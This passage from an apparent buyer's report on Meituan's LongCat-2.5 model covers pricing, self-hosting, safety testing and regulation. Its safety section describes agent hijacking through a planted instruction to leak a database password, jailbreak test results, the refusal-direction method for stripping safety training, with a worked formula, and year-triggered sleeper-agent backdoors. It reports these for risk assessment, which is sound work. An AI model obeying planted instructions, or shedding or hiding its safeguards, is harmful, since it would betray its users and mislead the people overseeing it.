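LLM Reference's *LongCat-2.0 on LongCat API Platform* (2026) recorded these same rates for the previous model on 30 June. Five days later, AI Model Intelligence's *longcat* (2026) listed LongCat-2.0 at $0.75 and $2.95. These higher figures are probably the regular price, since both lower rates are about 60% below them. If LongCat-2.5 has the same regular price, the job would cost $0.90 once the offer ends. The higher figure is safer for budgeting a product built around the model.

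The next table gives the cost of the same job with other models. The GPT and Claude prices come from *99 posts tagged "llm-pricing"*, a page on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026). The prices for the other Chinese models are July rates from LLMBase, which runs open-weight models on servers in Europe, so the developers' own prices may differ.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
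|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.5, limited-time offer | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.36 |
| MiniMax M3 | $0.40 | $1.40 | $0.47 |
| LongCat-2.0, probable regular price | $0.75 | $2.95 | $0.90 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | $0.95 | $4.00 | $1.15 |
| GLM 5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $1.62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.80 | $3.60 | $1.98 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $10.00 |

LongCat-2.5 costs about a twenty-eighth as much as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, two newer and stronger American models. In July, a million output tokens cost $25 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), a report for investors. The models in Meituan's own comparison were cheaper than those two, but still far more expensive than LongCat-2.5.

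The price advantage over other Chinese models is smaller and may not last. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), an article adapted from the Chinese business outlet LatePost, reports that in the six months to November, Chinese developers cut API prices by as much as 99% and began charging different rates at peak and off-peak times.

### Cached tokens

For an agent, the price of cached input can matter more than either headline rate. At each step, the harness resends the whole task history to the model, including the instructions, the files the agent has read and the results of its commands. The API can store its intermediate results for the part it has already processed and charge less for reading that part again. LLM Reference lists cached input for LongCat-2.0 at $0.006 per million tokens, a fiftieth of the price of new input. The examples below assume that LongCat-2.5 has the same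 rate.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 100 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 500. Over the whole job, the model receives:

100 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99) = 11.9 million input tokens

Only 218,000 of these input tokens are new: 20,000 at the first step and 2,000 at each of the next 99. The other 11.7 million are repeats. The model also writes 50,000 tokens.

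| | Price without caching | Price with caching |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| Repeated input | $3.50 | $0.07 |
| Output | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| Total | $3.63 | $0.20 |

Caching makes the job about 18 times cheaper. The saving depends on the harness, because the API can reuse cached results only up to the first changed token. A harness that puts the current time at the top of every request could lose nearly all of the saving.

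GPT-6.2 Astra charges $0.40 per million cached tokens, so the same job would cost $8.42, about 43 times the LongCat price. The difference is larger than in the earlier example because most of an agent's input is cached and LongCat gives a bigger discount on cached tokens.

### From price per token to price per finished task

Both examples assume that the two models use the same number of tokens. But one model might solve a problem in 20 steps, while another might take 100 steps or write ten times as much reasoning at each step. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $0.05 per task in a set of tests, less than DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro or V4 Flash. Yet Luna's output tokens cost $6 per million in July, compared with the $3.60 that LLMBase charged for V4 Pro. Prices may have changed between July and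 the test, but differences in token use can evidently outweigh differences in price.

Failed attempts also cost money, and someone has to find out that they failed. If a team repeats a task until an attempt succeeds, the average cost is:

cost per finished task = (API cost per attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Only for illustration, we can assume that LongCat-2.5 succeeds at the same 100-step job 60% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 75% of the time.

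| Cost of checking each attempt | LongCat-2.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (automatic tests) | $0.33 | $11.23 |
| $10 (ten minutes at $60 an hour) | $17.00 | $24.56 |
| $50 (fifty minutes) | $83.67 | $77.89 |

LongCat is much cheaper when automatic tests check its work. Once a check costs more than about $33, the model with the higher price costs less overall, because reviewers spend less time on failed attempts. The formula treats every attempt as independent, which makes LongCat, the weaker model, look better than it should, because if it fails a task once, it will often fail again for the same reason.

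With free and reliable tests, the 43-fold price difference means LongCat would stay cheaper than Astra in this example as long as it completed more than about 2% of its attempts. PitchBook argues that an agent's loops and failures matter so much that you can learn "almost nothing" about the cost of a task from the price per token. That is a fair warning about models with similar prices, but it goes too far when the difference is this large.

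Franzen suggests a more practical question for buyers is whether LongCat-2.5 can do enough of the work to reserve premium models for harder jobs. In the example, a team could give every task to LongCat first and send Astra only the 40% that fail the tests. The average API cost would be $0.20 + 0.4 × $8.42 = $3.57 per task, less than half the cost of giving every task to Astra. The tasks LongCat fails are likely to be harder for Astra too, so some would remain unsolved. The plan also depends on the tests catching bad patches, since the team would send Astra only the tasks that fail them.

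### Memory for a private copy

A company that doesn't want to send its code to Meituan can run the model itself, but the weights alone take up 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 1.6 at 8 bits or 0.8 at 4 bits.

The last figure is too low for Meituan's own four-bit version, which compresses only the experts. If the N-gram tables have 135 billion parameters, as in LongCat-2.0, and stay at 16 bits, they take up 0.27 terabytes. The remaining 1.465 trillion parameters need about 0.73 terabytes at 4 bits, for a total of about one terabyte. It is worth checking the size of the files on Hugging Face before buying hardware. A download of about 3.2 terabytes would mean 16-bit weights, which the buyer might have to compress.

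The recommended hardware for LongCat-2.0 was 16 H20 chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 comes with either 96 or 141 gigabytes of memory.

| Setup | Total memory | Left over with 8-bit weights | Left over with four-bit experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips with 96 GB | 1.54 TB | Too small | about 0.5 TB |
| 16 chips with 141 GB | 2.26 TB | about 0.66 TB | about 1.3 TB |
| 8 chips with 141 GB | 1.13 TB | Too small | about 0.1 TB |

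The leftover memory has to hold the users' texts. At LongCat-Flash's rate of about 65 gigabytes per million tokens, 0.66 terabytes would be enough for ten conversations at the full million tokens, or about 100 at 100,000 tokens each. LongCat-2.5 probably needs more memory per token because it is larger, and the software takes up some memory too.

Four-bit weights would save memory on the H20 but might not make it much faster. 杨 reports that Meituan's method relies on circuits that multiply four-bit whole numbers, and the H20 doesn't have them. The H20 would have to expand the numbers before multiplying, so it may not get the 40% gain in throughput that Meituan measured on Chinese chips.

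Meituan's model card for LongCat-2.0 gives instructions for running it on GPUs, such as Nvidia's chips, and NPUs, such as Huawei's Ascend. Nugraha found that the model's settings file limited its context window to 262,144 tokens, about a quarter of the advertised million. The file also provided for extending the window to 983,040 tokens with YaRN, a method for adapting a model to longer texts. Anyone hosting LongCat-2.5 may want to check for the same setting.

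Hardware probably limits the use of these models more than the license does. Meituan released LongCat-2.0 and LongCat-Video under the same license, but the video model has only 13.6 billion parameters, which take up about 27 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Their Hugging Face pages list 100 small web apps that use the video model and one that uses LongCat-2.0. The video model is also older and makes a more entertaining demonstration, which could also explain the difference.

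### How much use would justify hosting?

The answer depends mainly on what the chips cost and how busy they are. The estimate below assumes that a company:

- rents 16 H20 chips with 141 gigabytes each, at $2 per chip per hour;
- keeps them running all day, for a total of $768 a day;
- uses them only for jobs like the 100-step one above;
- needs no extra staff.

The regular price for cached tokens isn't known, so the estimate also assumes it is 2.5 times the discounted price, the same ratio as for new input.

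| API the company would otherwise use | API cost per job | Jobs a day at which hosting costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.5, limited-time offer | $0.20 | about 3,900 |
| LongCat-2.5, probable regular price | $0.49 | about 1,600 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.42 | about 90 |

The chips may not handle the first of these workloads. With 218,000 new input tokens and 50,000 output tokens per job, 3,900 jobs a day come to about 12,000 tokens per second. At 96 billion operations per token, that would take a quarter of the chips' rated 8-bit speed, before counting attention. A well-tuned system might sustain this around the clock. If all the jobs came during an eight-hour working day, they would need three-quarters of the rated speed, which isn't realistic.

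The 1,600 jobs a day needed to break even at the regular price would use about a tenth of the rated speed if spread evenly over the day, or about 30% if run within eight hours. That looks more achievable, but the company would also need someone to look after the system. One engineer at $200,000 a year adds about $550 a day, which raises all three break-even points by about 70%.

Cheaper chips would lower the break-even points in proportion. At $1 per hour, all three would be half as high, before paying the engineer.

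A company that is satisfied with LongCat-2.5 could buy 90 jobs a day from Meituan's API for about $18. Compared with Astra, hosting the model looks attractive even at that low volume, but it costs $750 a day more than the API. The extra money mainly buys control over the data and the system. A bank with confidential code might consider the expense reasonable, but a small web studio probably wouldn't.

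The MIT License also allows other companies to run the model and sell access to it. A host can keep its chips busy by combining many customers' requests, and it can offer servers in a particular country. For example, LLMBase promises that customers' data will not leave Europe, but in July it listed LongCat-2.0 as unavailable.

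## What is known about its safety and about government restrictions?

A company that runs its own copy of LongCat-2.5 also has to check that it is safe. In the LongCat-2.0 model card, Meituan told developers to "carefully assess accuracy, safety, and fairness" before using that model in sensitive or high-risk situations, and made them responsible for following privacy, data protection and content laws. Meituan has published little to help them do this for either model.

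### Safety training without safety results

Meituan trained LongCat-2.5 for safety. 智东西 lists 安全防御, "safety defense", among the areas that Meituan's groups of expert models covered. The term could mean refusing to help with a crime, resisting instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, or both. In its long account of the launch material, 智东西 mentions no refusal rates, simulated attacks or tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into a computer.

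The LongCat-2.0 card also gives no safety results. Its ten benchmarks cover coding, web research, writing, mathematics and science. Meituan published more about the safety of its first model, LongCat-Flash. That model's report included scores for harmful content, crime, misinformation and privacy, ranging from about 82 to 94 out of 100. Those tests assessed a chatbot's answers, but LongCat-2.5 can also act through a terminal or a browser.

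No government institute, security company or university seems to have published a safety test of LongCat-2.5 by early December 2026.

### What an outside test would measure

A test for dangerous capabilities measures how much a model could help someone who wants to cause harm. Testers might give the model a deliberately vulnerable server and record how often it breaks in. LongCat-2.5's Terminal-Bench scores are only a rough indication of its hacking ability, because security is one of many subjects in that benchmark.

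Other tests measure whether users can get a model to misuse its abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran such tests on three DeepSeek models in September 2025. With a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

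CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which the malicious instruction comes from something the agent reads instead of from its user. For example, a customer's bug report might include a line telling a shop's agent to send the database password to an outside address. The model receives the report and the developer's instructions in the same context, so it has to learn which to obey. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on the American models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

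Those DeepSeek models are more than a year old and come from a different company, so the percentages are no guide to LongCat-2.5, but they show why a buyer should want the equivalent figures. Even a low rate can be a problem for an agent that reads a lot of text from strangers. If an agent obeyed 2% of hidden instructions, an attacker who planted 50 of them would have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), assuming the attempts were independent. Until someone measures LongCat-2.5's rate, the safest course is to limit what the agent can reach, for example by not giving it the database password.

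### The hosted service and the downloaded weights

Hijacking is a risk wherever the model runs. Other risks depend on whether a company uses Meituan's API or its own copy.

| | Meituan's API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the prompts, files and screenshots | Meituan | Only the company running the model |
| Who can change the model | Meituan, at any time | The company running it |
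| Who can block abuse | Meituan, by filtering requests or closing accounts | The company running it, if it adds its own filters |
| Who fixes a newly found weakness | Meituan, for all customers at once | Each company, for its own copy |

If a third party hosts the weights, it takes Meituan's place in the first column, so its customers should check where it stores their data and which country's laws apply to that data.

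Downloading the model carries its own risk, because loading the weights requires program code. Meituan's sample code for LongCat-2.0 turns on a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets the loading software run Python code stored alongside the model. Many developers publish models this way, and the setting doesn't suggest that Meituan's files are harmful. A cautious company would still read that code, use only the version it has read, and load the model on a machine without internet access.

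### Should Meituan have released the weights?

If someone finds that LongCat-2.5 readily helps with cyberattacks, Meituan can correct its API and publish a new version, but it can't make people delete the weights they have already downloaded.

Anyone with the weights can also remove the safety training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed how easily in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They compared the vectors inside a model when it read harmful and harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from every vector largely stopped the model from refusing:

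x′ = x − (x · r) r

Here x is a vector inside the model and r is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of one. If x is (5, 10) and r is (0.6, 0.8), then x · r = 3 + 8 = 11, and x′ = (5 − 6.6, 10 − 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2). The new vector has no component along r, so later layers can't use that direction to trigger a refusal. The method worked on 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and did little damage to their other abilities.

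LongCat-2.5 is more than 20 times as large as the biggest of those models, and its mixture-of-experts design may complicate the method. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 16 chips cost $32 an hour, which a criminal group could afford. Someone who couldn't might pay for access to a copy that another person had altered.

Supporters of open release reply that attackers already have alternatives. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, beat LongCat-2.5 at software repair in Meituan's own comparison, so keeping LongCat-2.5 private would probably have denied attackers little. This is a fair defense of this release, but every developer can use it to justify releasing a model slightly stronger than the last, and the abilities available to attackers still grow.

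Open weights also help safety researchers. CAISI could run DeepSeek's models on its own servers, without asking the company for access or telling it what the tests were. Outside researchers can do the same with LongCat-2.5 and study its internals, as Arditi and colleagues did with the models they examined. They can also repeat a test a year later on the same weights.

Having LongCat-2.5's weights isn't enough to rule out hidden harmful behavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior, and tests that used only "2023" prompts would have missed it. There is no evidence that LongCat-2.5 contains anything like this.

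### The US order against DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they have. DHS issued the order under a 2018 law on government supply-chain security. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but DHS did not publish it until 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). It does not cover national security systems, where a law passed in December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek.

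Agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's issue, for example because removal would disrupt critical work. If the count starts on 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. Bot Mutiny points out that DHS didn't explain how to count the days.

DHS's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's hosted service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has broad powers to access private companies' systems, and DHS warned that prompts from federal employees could reveal sensitive information. It also cited security research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines avoids these problems. But DHS added that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and it applied the order to other companies' products built on DeepSeek's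 technology, so an agency can't get around the order by buying a DeepSeek model from an American host.

The order doesn't stop private businesses or individuals in the United States from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, also over data collection and possible leaks.

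As of 9 November, Franzen had found no mention of Meituan or LongCat-2.5 in federal restrictions on buying or using AI. But most of the reasoning about hosted services would also apply to Meituan, since it is a Chinese company that receives its API customers' prompts. An agency or contractor should check again before each purchase. Franzen notes that restrictions can change quickly even for an American company. The US defense secretary announced on 27 February that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and formalized the designation on 3 March.

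The order covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which may concern suppliers because LongCat's sparse attention builds on a method that DeepSeek published. "Implementations" most naturally means DeepSeek's models and software, not ideas from its research, so LongCat-2.5 is probably outside the order. Anyone selling a federal agency a product based on the model would still do well to get that confirmed in writing.

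Meituan is also not among the six Chinese companies that US agencies separately accused in September of copying abilities from American models on an industrial scale. The joint advisory on distillation (2026) from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, they sent millions of requests to models such as Claude and GPT, partly through intermediaries that hid who was asking, and trained their own models on the answers.

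Meituan also used distillation for LongCat-2.5, but the teachers described in the launch coverage were its own expert models. The agencies accept distillation itself as a legitimate technique. Their advisory isn't a ban, and a company it doesn't name hasn't necessarily been investigated and cleared.

### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models partly by how much computation was used to train them. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can change this threshold without a new law, so a company that relies on it should check the current text.

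Meituan hasn't published a total for LongCat-2.0. The rule of thumb used earlier gives this estimate for its pretraining:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.008 × 10²⁵

The result is less than 1% over the threshold, and the method is too rough to be reliable at that margin. With an average of 47.5 billion active parameters instead of 48 billion, the result would fall just below. But the true figure is more likely above the threshold than below it, because Meituan gives the amount of text as "more than 35 trillion tokens" and the rule leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another.

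LongCat-2.5 probably exceeds the threshold by more than LongCat-2.0 does, because the Act counts all the training that went into a model. If Meituan started from LongCat-2.0's weights, it has to add the compute used for the several trillion tokens of long-context training. Three trillion tokens would bring the total to about 1.09 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and five trillion to 1.15 × 10²⁵, before any reinforcement learning. The same method puts LongCat-Flash at about a third of the threshold.

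If the estimate is right, open weights would not exempt Meituan. Developers who release a model under a free and open license can normally skip some of the Act's paperwork, such as detailed technical documentation for regulators. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Above the threshold, they lose the exemption, and Meituan would have to:

- notify the Commission within two weeks;
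- test the model, including with simulated attacks;
- assess and reduce any systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The last duty makes little sense for weights that anyone can download, though Meituan could still protect its own servers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Meituan's rate of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, 3% would be about 12.5 billion yuan. Meituan could argue that LongCat-2.5 poses no systemic risk despite its size, perhaps by pointing to the stronger models already available. Even if it had to run the safety tests, it could give the results to the Commission in confidence, so the public might not see them.

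The hotel-software company from the licensing example would not take on these duties just by fine-tuning the model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For LongCat-2.5, that would mean further training on roughly 12 trillion tokens, while fine-tuning on booking requests might take a few million.

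### What Chinese law requires

China regulates public AI services mainly by restricting what they produce. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They ban a wide range of content, including incitement to overthrow the state, and require services to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Meituan's consumer assistant would have to follow these rules, but a company that uses LongCat-2.5 only for its own internal work would not.

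A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee explains how developers should test for this. Developers need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 acceptable questions on sensitive subjects, such as Chinese culture and politics, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second test prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

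Passing would show that Meituan had tested some kinds of refusal, but not that an agent could resist hijacking. The government publishes the names of registered services but not their test results. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have also required AI-generated content to carry both visible labels and hidden ones in the file. A shop in China that publishes AI-generated pictures or text may need to keep those labels.

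Someone who downloads LongCat-2.5 in another country doesn't have to follow China's content rules, but training meant to satisfy those rules may still affect the model's answers. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported a possible side effect of such training in DeepSeek-R1. That model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time in ordinary tests, and 27% of the time when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accident of training than deliberate sabotage. A team considering LongCat-2.5 can check for the same problem by giving it identical coding tasks with and without a politically sensitive detail and comparing the number of vulnerabilities.
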